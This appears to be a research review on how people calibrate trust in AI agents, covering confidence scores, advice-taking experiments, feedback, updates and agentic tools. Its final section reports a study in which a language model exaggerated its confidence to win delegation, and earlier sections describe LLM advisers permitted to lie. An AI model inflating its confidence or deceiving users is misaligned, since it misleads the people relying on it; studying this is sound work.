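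Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence score. With the standard scores, the best strategy was to accept answers above 50% confidence. The best cut-off was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. With the reversed scores, the AI was probably right when its confidence was low and probably wrong when it was high. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged about 97% of answers correctly in every version.

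| Confidence scores | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard scores. With the reversed scores, they began below chance because they took the scores at face value, and many never recovered.

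Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model that has two changing quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers the perceived chance that the AI is right at every confidence level. Sensitivity, *w*, determines how much that chance depends on the AI's reported confidence. If *c* is the reported confidence and *v* is the chance that the participant thinks the AI is right, then:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

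The logarithms keep the result between 0 and 1. If *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, the participant accepts every score as given. If *w* is 0, she ignores the scores, and if it is negative, she treats high confidence as a bad sign.

After each trial, both quantities change in proportion to the *prediction error*, which is the difference between what happened and what she expected. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe how animals learn to associate events:

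new *b* = old *b* + learning rate × (outcome − *v*)

new *w* = old *w* + learning rate × (outcome − *v*) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. According to the fitted model, the average participant started with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so when the AI reported 90% confidence, she would have thought it 89% likely to be right. If both learning rates are 0.2 and the AI is wrong, her estimate falls to 75% the next time it reports 90% confidence. If the AI is right, her estimate rises only to 90%, because she already expected a correct answer.

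The model allows different learning rates for right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, people adjusted their baseline trust faster when it was wrong (a rate of 0.46) than when it was right (0.29). With the underconfident AI, they adjusted it faster when the AI was right (0.51 against 0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people give more weight to the most informative errors. If so, people don't always learn more from failures than from successes. However, the individual rates are uncertain because the model fits six values for each person to only 50 yes-or-no judgements, even though it also uses data from the rest of the group.

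With the reversed scores, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they got 60% or less right in the last 20 trials. This cut-off is rough, since someone who guessed throughout would have a 13% chance of being counted as a learner.

By the end, the average sensitivity was about −2.2 among learners and almost zero among non-learners. Most non-learners had therefore stopped taking high confidence as a good sign but had not started taking it as a bad one. Some may still have been learning to do so, because a gradual shift from positive to negative sensitivity passes through zero. Fifty trials are too few to tell how many would eventually have learned.

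The learners also had much higher learning rates for sensitivity, especially when the AI was wrong (0.50 against 0.015). Li and Steyvers had divided people by how well they learned, so these rates do little to explain why the groups differed.

### Can people be slow to update and quick to lose trust?

Biswas and colleagues' participants changed their beliefs less than Bayesian updating would predict, while Yang and colleagues' participants lost trust faster after failures than they gained it after successes. These findings are compatible because trust can fall faster than it rises even when both changes are smaller than Bayesian updating would predict.

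A person can be slow by the first standard and still react more to failures than to successes. The half-rate updater in our example gains 2.5 points after a success and loses about 6 after a failure. A belief above 50% has more room to fall than to rise, so even a perfect Bayesian will usually react more strongly to a good agent's mistakes than to its successes. At a belief of 75%, the Bayesian's losses will be three times as large as her gains, about the ratio Yang and colleagues found.

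If we treat the trust slider as a probability, we can also compare the size of the participants' reactions with the benchmark. Suppose someone has a prior worth five observations and a belief that stays around 70%, close to the average trust at the end of the experiment. Over the 39 recorded changes, this person's average Bayesian step would be about +1.5 points after a success and −3.5 after a failure. The participants' average changes were between +1.2 and +1.9 after successes and between −3.7 and −5.0 after failures, so their reactions to mistakes were only somewhat stronger than the benchmark. A heavier prior would make the Bayesian steps smaller and the participants' reactions look more excessive.

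The results of the memory task only partly fit this account. A Bayesian who thinks highly of an aid should be more surprised by its mistakes, so the group with the 90% aid should have lost more trust after each mistake than the group with the 70% aid. Yang and colleagues detected no such difference, though with 75 people divided among three groups, they could have missed a modest one.

A failure is also stronger evidence about the next trial in some experiments than in others. When a pump stops responding, it will probably still be broken on the next trial, so a large loss of trust is sensible even after many successes. When an aid picks the wrong photograph, the mistake is much weaker evidence about its next recommendation. The Bayesian benchmark assumes that capability is constant, as it was in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. But a participant who thought the AI might get better or worse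 would have reason to react more strongly to recent results.

People may also change their trust more readily than their estimates. Someone who followed bad advice may feel let down without expecting the agent to be wrong more often. Biswas and colleagues asked for both a probability and a trust rating after every trial, so their data could show whether mistakes affect the two differently.

Several patterns can produce an average rate of one-half. People may usually move half as far as they should, or some may make the full Bayesian step on half the trials and leave the slider where it is on the rest. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates whether people change their reported belief from how far they move it when they do. The average could also combine small reactions to successes with nearly full reactions to failures.

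An experimenter could test several of these explanations by showing two groups the same sequence of right and wrong answers from Blue, but telling one group that Blue's accuracy cannot change and the other that Blue may develop a fault. After each image, everyone would rate their trust in Blue and estimate its chance of being right. If a mistake lowered both measures sharply only in the second group, fear of a lasting fault would be the likely cause. If a mistake lowered trust sharply in both groups but barely changed the estimates, people would be losing trust faster than they revised their beliefs about Blue's accuracy.

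## When does experience fail to correct people's view of an agent?

Bayes' rule and the Rescorla–Wagner rule both take as input whether the agent was right. In everyday life, people often don't find out. Someone who asks a chatbot why her lemon tree is losing its leaves may follow the advice and see the tree recover, but it might have recovered anyway. Even people who do see the outcomes don't always change their view of the agent.

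### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people can tell good advisers from bad ones over a few conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It goes down.) The questions were hard enough that people did no better than guessing.

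Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered each one again. The adviser, usually a language model, was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, which was the test, it always argued against the participant's initial answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

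In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who got no feedback. The two experiments ran at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 therefore assigned 420 students at random to feedback or no feedback. It also gave some of them a one-line hint stating an answer, without any reasons, in place of each conversation. Experiment 4 compared a language model with human advisers, using 263 adults recruited online, who all got feedback. The percentages who adopted the adviser's answer in the test were:

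| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
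| 4 | Language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

A language model's record made a large difference when people received feedback, but no detectable difference when they did not. In Experiment 3, people without feedback followed the adviser that had always been wrong ten points more often than the helpful one, though that gap could easily be chance. With about 100 people in the comparison, the true difference could be as much as ten points in favour of the helpful adviser, but it is very unlikely to be close to the 46 points found with feedback.

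People relied heavily on the language model from the start. In Experiment 4, people who disagreed with it in their first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin by trusting language models and lose that trust only when they see the models fail. This seems mostly right, although good results also increased reliance a little. In Experiment 1, people adopted the helpful adviser's answer in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth.

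People who got no feedback still noticed some of the bad advice. When the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations of Experiment 2, they adopted the helpful adviser's answer 83% of the time and the unhelpful one's 53% of the time. Afterwards they also rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often. Yet in the test they followed it just as readily as the helpful one. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

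Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, but the adviser's record mattered in both. When people got feedback, they adopted the helpful adviser's answer about three times as often as the unhelpful one's in conversations, and about four times as often with hints. A one-line hint can't build rapport, so people seem to have treated the record simply as evidence of how often the adviser was right.

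The human advisers were other participants with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. A perfect record hardly helped them, perhaps because they explained even right answers badly. When they argued for a right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% for the language model. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The researchers didn't tell participants what kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human thought it was an AI. The experiment therefore compares skilled and unskilled arguers at least as much as it compares machines and people.

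### How far these results go

People can learn something from four conversations about an adviser that is always right or always wrong, but not about most real agents. Green, an agent that was 60% accurate, had an 8% chance of doing at least as well as Blue, which was 90% accurate, over ten practice images each. With four images each, the chance would be about 27%.

The choice of test question also makes a large difference to the results. People with feedback followed the unhelpful adviser 61% of the time in Experiment 1 but only 21% in Experiment 3. Experiment 1 used the question that each participant had been least confident about, or close to it. Average confidence was 21% on a scale where 0% means a coin toss, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. Experiment 3 used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Average confidence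 was 95%, or about a 98% chance of being right.

In a two-choice question, it makes sense to switch if the adviser is more likely to be right than you are. By that rule, switching was justified only if the adviser's record suggested an accuracy above 60% in Experiment 1 and above 98% in Experiment 3. Four right answers can't establish an accuracy above 98%. Still, the 67% who gave in to the helpful adviser weren't necessarily foolish, because people's confidence was a poor guide on these questions. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

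But in Experiment 3, the participant's first answer to the test question was always right and the adviser was always wrong, so all of those 67% gave up a correct answer. The figure measures how much influence a good record gives an adviser. A participant who had learned exactly how far to trust the adviser might have done no better.

In Experiment 1, 61% followed the unhelpful adviser after seeing it fail four times out of four, although anyone who expected it to be wrong again should have kept their own answer. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because people were so unsure of these answers. The researchers also paid nothing for correct answers, so people had little reason to resist a fluent argument.

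The biggest limit is that every adviser, whatever its record, agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions. The researchers picked two questions that each participant had confidently got right and two that she had confidently got wrong. When people can't check an agent's answers, they would normally judge it by whether it agrees with them, and this design removed that evidence.

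### Judging an agent by whether it agrees

Suppose our participant never learns which bags contain knives, but she is sure about some of the images. She can check how often each agent agrees with her on those. If her mistakes are unrelated to the agents' and there are only two possible answers, the difference between their rates of agreement is:

difference in agreement = (2 × her accuracy − 1) × difference in the agents' accuracy

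If she is right on 95% of the images she is sure about, the difference in agreement will be 0.9 × 30, or 27 points, close to the true gap of 30 points between Blue and Green. The cue gets weaker as her judgement gets worse:

| Her accuracy when she feels sure | Agreement with Blue | Agreement with Green |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 75% | 70% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

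In the last row she would think Green was better. Jones and colleagues chose questions that put everyone in the 50% row, where agreement is uninformative. They point this out, and cite two earlier studies in which people learned to tell good human advisers from bad ones without feedback. Their no-feedback results therefore apply to cases where the usual cue fails, and don't show that people can never learn without feedback.

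Agreement is also misleading when the agent makes the same mistakes as the person. If Green and our participant both overlook knives that lie edge-on, they will agree that those bags are safe, and each agreement will make Green look better than it is.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use this cue. Their 301 participants predicted the outcomes of 30 speed dates, with a model's help and no feedback. In a pilot study, people had felt confident about the first 20 dates and had mostly made the same prediction for each. Three models agreed with the majority prediction on 40%, 70% and 100% of these dates, but each was right on 14 of the 20.

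The three models made identical predictions for the last ten dates, which were ones that people found hard. People who had worked with the most agreeable model switched to its answer about half a standard deviation more often than those who had worked with the least agreeable one. They relied on it more whether it was right or wrong, and also thought it was more accurate.

People could have learned the most from the model that agreed least often with the majority prediction. The researchers had placed all eight of its agreements on dates that most people got right, so its agreement would have been a good reason to feel sure. The model that always sided with the majority repeated all of the majority's mistakes, so its agreement was no evidence that a prediction was right.

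In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin showed participants how many of the first 20 predictions the model had got right. The model was right on either 50% or 80% of them, and it agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80%. With this score, people relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a detectable overall effect on their reliance.

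When the model was 80% accurate, people even seemed to rely on it slightly less if it had agreed with them often, although this difference could be chance. Relying on it less would be reasonable, because frequent agreement gives a person less evidence that the model is better than she is. Suppose a participant disagrees with the model on ten of the 20 dates and then learns that it got 16 right. It was wrong on only four, so she was right on at most four of their ten disagreements and at most 14 dates overall, fewer than the model. If they had disagreed on only four dates, she could have got all 20 right.

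A third experiment, again without feedback, varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less when it disagreed with them on dates they felt sure about, but only if it had mostly agreed with them on other dates they felt sure about. If its agreements came on dates where they were unsure, those disagreements made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin suggest that people look first for obvious mistakes, and then for signs that the model is competent.

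This last result needs to be replicated. The groups agreed with the model at different rates, so the researchers analysed only the 308 of 402 people who had agreed with it on at most eight of the 12 opening dates. Excluding the others may have left groups that differed in ways random assignment would have prevented.

### An aid that improved without gaining trust

An agent's capability can also change while someone is using it. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange when the split was 51 to 49. An automated aid advised them on each of 300 trials. For one group, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, by ten percentage points every 50 trials. For the other group, it fell from 100% to 50% in the same steps. Participants rated their trust every ten trials and never learned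 which answers were correct.

Trust in the worsening aid started high and fell, as it should have, but trust in the improving aid fell too. In a second experiment, the researchers started the improving aid at 70% instead of 50%, and trust in it rose. They conclude that trust is hard to rebuild after people have used an unreliable system, so people should not start using a system until it is reliable enough.

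The lack of feedback may explain part of this. Participants could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with what they saw, and the images were hard. Someone who was right 70% of the time alone would agree with the aid on 50% of trials when it was guessing and on 70% when it was perfect. If the aid's accuracy rose by 50 points over 300 trials, that person would see agreement rise by only 20 points.

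That can't be the whole explanation, because trust rose for the aid that started at 70%, even though its visible improvement would have been smaller still, with agreement rising only from 58% to 70%. Expectations may account for the difference. An aid that agrees with someone only half the time will disappoint her if she expected a good one, and she may not notice that it is slowly improving.

The aid's reliability also affected trust more when people were more confident in themselves. This makes sense if people were using their own judgement to check the aid, because someone who thinks she is guessing has little reason to blame the aid when it disagrees with her.

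Rittenberg and colleagues found that people's scores followed the aid's reliability even as trust fell, which suggested that they were still using it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured use of the aid directly by asking people to answer before and after seeing its advice. Trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid got worse. The switch rate, which is how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice, rose by about two percentage points per block in the first group and fell by about three in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

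Holland and colleagues take this result as evidence that reliance can change without a change in trust. The same result could also occur if people never changed how they used the aid. Suppose a participant is right on 70% of images alone. When the aid disagrees with her, she switches to its answer 40% of the time if her first answer was wrong, because those images tend to look unclear, and 20% of the time if it was right. With an aid that is right half the time, she is right in 70% of disagreements, so her overall switch rate is 26%. With a perfect aid, they disagree only when she is wrong, so her switch rate rises to 40% even though she has learned nothing about the aid.

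Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing switch rates on the same images, with the same advice, at different stages of the session. Another weakness is that Holland and colleagues dropped 59 of their 139 participants because their first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time. Some of these people were probably not paying attention, but others may have found the task hard and needed the aid most.

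In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli repeated the design with 80 people and told them the correct answer after every trial. Trust still showed no detectable change as the aid's reliability rose or fell, which suggests that missing feedback was not the main problem. People whose aid started out perfect trusted it more throughout than the other group did, even though both groups' aids were right on 75% of trials overall.

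This suggests that first impressions can last through 300 trials of feedback. But the difference between the groups is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test seems to treat several ratings from one person as ratings from different people. Participants may also have read "I can trust the automated system" as being about the aid in general and stuck to their first answer.

Feedback had a large effect in Jones and colleagues' experiments and apparently little effect in Holland and Neyedli's. The task probably explains much of the difference. Jones and colleagues' advisers either failed every time or never failed, on questions that participants had just discussed and felt sure about. Holland and Neyedli's aid went from ten mistakes in one block of 50 trials to five in the next. Participants would have had to keep some kind of count to notice that change while judging hundreds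 of nearly identical images.

### A robot dog that paid attention

People may see an agent's mistakes clearly and still give more weight to something else. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched an outdoor area with a robot dog for cubes that would help them decipher a code. A hidden operator controlled the robot. It found useful cubes for half the students, but usually found useless ones or none for the other half.

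The researchers also varied how attentive the robot was. The attentive version followed the student around, danced when she found a useful cube and hung its head when she didn't. The inattentive version kept its distance and ignored her results. Each student then answered nine shape puzzles, seeing the robot's recommendation before each answer. The robot recommended a wrong answer on five of them, and the researchers counted how often students chose that answer.

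Students whose robot had been attentive but bad at searching followed its wrong recommendations about as often as students whose robot had been good at searching, and reported similar trust in its abilities. Only the robot that was both bad at searching and inattentive lost much trust. One student said of an attentive robot that "it made me feel that I could count on it".

The trust questionnaire provides stronger evidence than the puzzles, where the key difference was only borderline significant. With about 20 students in each group, the study was also too small to establish that students trusted the attentive but incompetent robot as much as a competent one. No group solved the puzzles without a robot, so we don't know how often people would have chosen those wrong answers anyway.

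Students rated the robots that searched well as more competent on average (7.0 out of 9, compared with 5.5 for those that searched badly). But Manor and colleagues don't report these ratings separately for attentive and inattentive robots, so we can't tell whether attentiveness made the bad searcher seem more capable or whether students trusted it despite knowing it was bad. In interviews, some said its social skills showed how sophisticated it was, which suggests the first explanation. Others sympathised with its mistakes because they made similar ones themselves.

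In the transcripts from Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants were more likely to adopt a language model's answer if it flattered them in its first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Experimenters who want to study capability alone should still give every agent the same manner, because a friendlier agent may seem more capable.

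### What people need in order to learn

People need to see what happens after every kind of answer the agent gives. Suppose airport staff open a bag only when Blue reports a knife. They will discover all of its false alarms but none of the knives it misses. After a year they may think Blue is too cautious, without knowing how many knives it missed. Lu and Yin give the example of college admissions, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. An airport could at least open a random sample of the bags Blue has cleared.

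The agent also has to make enough mistakes for people to notice. About 12% of users would see Blue get 20 images in a row right. Better agents take much longer to judge. Over 100 trials, an agent that is 99% accurate has a 37% chance of making no mistakes, and one that is 98% accurate has a 13% chance. Many people would be unable to tell which of these two they were using, even with perfect feedback, although one makes twice as many mistakes.

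People learn an agent's capability most easily when it stays the same. A participant in Holland and Neyedli's experiment who counted every outcome equally would have ended with an estimate of 75% in either group, although by then the aid was perfect in one group and guessing in the other. She could have improved her estimate by counting only the last 20 trials, but chance would then have affected it more. Telling people when an agent has changed would let them discard earlier outcomes only when those outcomes no longer apply.

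Finally, experience can correct people's view of an agent only if they keep using it, or at least keep seeing its answers. Suppose everyone tries Blue on five images and gives up on it if it gets two or more wrong. About 8% of them will give up, and if they no longer see its advice, experience won't correct their low opinion. People who overrate Green keep using it, so they will find out how bad it is if they can see the outcomes. Low opinions may therefore last longer than high ones, even among people who learn equally well from successes and failures.

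Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants the AI's answer on every trial, even when they had chosen to work alone. A real product could similarly record what it would have advised and let people compare that with what happened. Someone who gave up on Blue after a bad start could then discover that she had been unlucky.

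## Do laboratory measures of trust apply to AI agents in everyday use?

In most experiments so far, the agent had one fixed accuracy, each task took seconds, and the experimenter knew every right answer. The agent also had nothing to gain from people's trust. These conditions seldom hold when people use an AI agent at work. The agent may be excellent at one job and poor at the next, its maker may replace it with a new version, and mistakes may go undiscovered for months.

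### Pharmacists and a real pill-recognition system

Most participants have also been students or online volunteers doing artificial tasks. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tried the trial-by-trial method on 50 licensed US pharmacists in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*. On each trial, a pharmacist compared a picture of the prescribed pills with a picture of the pills in the bottle, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist did 100 trials alone, 100 with the AI's verdict on screen from the start, and 100 in which the AI intervened only when it disagreed with the pharmacist. After every trial with the AI, the pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100.

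A correct answer from the AI changed the pharmacists' trust by 3.0 points on average, and a mistake changed it by 15.8, more than five times as much. In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, mistakes changed trust about three times as much as successes. The pharmacists' higher ratio may be reasonable, because a Bayesian who thought the AI was right 84% of the time would show about the same ratio, and the AI was actually right 79% of the time. The size of the drops is harder to justify. Someone with a belief near 79% and a prior worth five observations should lower that belief by only about two points per mistake, averaged over 100 trials. The pharmacists may have used the slider partly to react to the latest answer, or felt that an error with medicine deserved a harsher rating.

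Trust fell by about 18 points when the AI interrupted to dispute a correct acceptance, compared with 16 when its mistaken verdict was visible from the start. But the paper's counts for each kind of mistake don't match its description of the trials, so this comparison is less reliable than the overall one.

A real system made the mistakes, and in 93% of them it confused pills of the same colour and shape. But Kim and colleagues lowered its accuracy from the normal 98.5% to 79% by choosing more images that it got wrong. At 98.5% accuracy, about 22% of the pharmacists would have seen no mistakes in 100 trials. The researchers also analysed only trust ratings, so we don't know whether pharmacists who lost trust went on to overrule the AI more often.

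### Generalising from one answer

A pill-recognition system does one job, but people use the same language model to write emails, check contracts and explain tax rules. They can't test it on every task, so they generalise from the answers they have seen, much as participants in Biswas and colleagues' study carried their opinion of an assistant from one task to the next.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people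 didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to produce a change.

A more capable model can be less useful if people generalise from what it does well to tasks it fails at. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a user who realises this gives it only arithmetic questions, so all its answers are correct. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which most people expect to be easier. If the user concludes that it is good at all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. Real models made similar errors. Llama 2, for example, correctly tracked which positions some footballers had swapped, then failed on an almost identical question.

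To compare eight models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score for one question = *b* if the model is right, or α × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

Here *b* is the estimated chance that the model is right, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The researchers averaged these scores and divided by the highest possible average. With α at 1, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569). With α at 99, which suits someone who would use a model only if 99% sure it was right, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379), slightly below the much smaller Alpaca (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when wrong answers matter much more than right ones.

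That conclusion is stronger than the scores support. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions a model gets wrong, however few there are. People would have been only one or two percentage points more confident about GPT-4's wrong answers than about Alpaca's, and making fewer of them barely raises GPT-4's score. These confidence estimates came from a program the researchers had trained on the survey answers, and nobody in the study chose which tasks to give to which model. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people would do better with a less capable model, although it is good evidence that they generalise in predictable ways.

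People also have trouble judging whether a particular answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from three models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence would be higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's confidence would be higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

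People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so even someone who knew a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on them. This choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials on which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were much closer to its accuracy. Matching the wording to a model's confidence helps only if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models' stated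 confidence is still, on average, higher than their accuracy justifies.

### Choosing between an old and a new version

When a company updates an agent, users have to decide whether their experience with the old version still applies. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat studied this decision in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), with 280 people and a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The system then picked a new version from a ready-made set, based on how well it matched the corrections. The researchers warned participants that a new version could be worse than the old one.

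One group received each update automatically, with only a notice. The other three groups watched both versions play side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups watched them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

An update can fix the moves that someone corrected and still make the agent play worse everywhere else. When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the most contrasting board made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board. The second group therefore accepted more than half of the harmful updates.

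After the last round, participants compared the agent's skill with their own on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equal. The average was 3.64 in the group that saw contrasting boards, 3.13 in the group that saw familiar boards and 3.09 in the group that got only a notice. Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play one more game for a bonus. The contrast group handed over the game most often, but only its difference from the random-board group was statistically significant. Within the contrast group, people who delegated had better agents than those who didn't, which suggests that their reliance depended on the agent's skill. The researchers found no such difference in the other groups.

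Solomon and colleagues needed a rule for scoring both versions in order to find the most contrasting board. A developer with such a rule could simply tell users which version scored higher, but there is often no single score to report for updates to a general-purpose agent.

### When the agent acts instead of advising

Someone can ignore bad advice, but she can't take back an email that an agent has already sent. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each of five tasks, they rated it from 1 to 5 on several questions. The averages included:

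| Task | How well it succeeded | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as a risk of the email task. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning that people regret an action they would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. But the task was to have the agent send an email, so the students had arguably authorised it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the message but still thought it should have paused for review.

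The researchers suggest that trust fell because the email was irreversible and someone else would see it. The students also rated the agent's performance lower on this task, which could explain some of the lower trust. Poor performance is a less convincing explanation for the demand for approval, which was far higher than for any other task. The task with the highest stakes, checking a submission, doesn't separate the effect of stakes from that of irreversibility, because the agent only recommended a file and left the student to submit it.

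A single trust rating is ambiguous when an agent can take actions for the user. A student who rates an email agent 3 out of 5 may doubt that it can write a good email, or may think it writes well but shouldn't send anything without asking. An experimenter can separate these two judgments by asking one question about how likely the agent is to do the task well and another about what it should be allowed to do without permission.

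### Long tasks without an answer key

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to work with a coding agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information and justify it.

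When left to itself, the agent tended to build this substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. Suppose it labels everyone who works long hours as likely to leave, then uses working hours to predict who has that label. The predictions will be almost perfect, but they can't be used to tell who actually leaves. Eleven of the 15 participants who produced a model had this flaw in their work, and none of them noticed it.

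Ma and colleagues found that people who had reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68). They found no significant association between trust and the quality of the work, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a correlation of 0.4. Nobody marked the work during the session, so the trusting participants had little evidence of success on which to base their confidence. Jones and colleagues' participants likewise kept following a bad language-model adviser when they got no feedback.

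Self-reports were also a poor guide to how people delegated. Before the session, participants rated their usual involvement on a five-level scale, from leaving everything to the agent to staying fully involved. Researchers then rated the recordings on the same scale. Participants with little data-science experience were about one level less involved than they had said, while experts were close to their own description. The unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap, since the question was about their normal work.

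Participants who were more involved understood their models better but finished less of the task. Two designers would have received full marks for completion because they finished every required part, but they could answer none of the questions about how their models worked.

Researchers can measure reliance on work like this, but someone has to judge the result. Two researchers checked each notebook against a fixed list of requirements. In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed work that contained known errors. In one case, 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use a product, but nobody noticed a conclusion that its own figures contradicted. Planting errors gives the experimenter some known answers to score against, even when the task as a whole has no answer key.

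### When exaggerating confidence pays

In laboratory studies, the experimenter scripts the agent's recommendations, so they do not depend on whether people follow them. A commercial agent may have been trained in ways that reward use, and it could then report its confidence in ways that increase use. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analysed this possibility with a mathematical model and then tested a language model in the same situation.

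In the game, an agent knows whether it will probably succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself. The agent earns its fee even if it fails, but a failure may damage its reputation. If the user does the task herself, she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded.

The researchers prove that always reporting honestly is not a stable strategy in the two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a high-confidence report. The agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation, so it would have no reason to stay honest.

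The researchers had the language model play the agent and told it the true chance that it would succeed. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably get right and on 56% of those it would probably get wrong. If the two kinds of task were equally common, only 64% of its high-confidence claims would be about tasks it would probably get right.

The researchers also used real mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chance of answering correctly. Its average confidence was about 10 percentage points above its accuracy when they asked directly and 19 points above it in the game. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well in the game, where it was 13.9 points higher for right answers, compared with 28.5 points when they asked directly.

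People may find it harder to correct for an agent that gives the same report on easy and hard tasks than for one that is overconfident in the ordinary way. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to adjust for an AI whose scores were consistently too high, because a lower score still meant a lower chance of being right. When the reports are identical, users can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones by adjusting them. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reports would eliminate 68% of what a user could gain from delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model exaggerated could recover less than a third of that loss.

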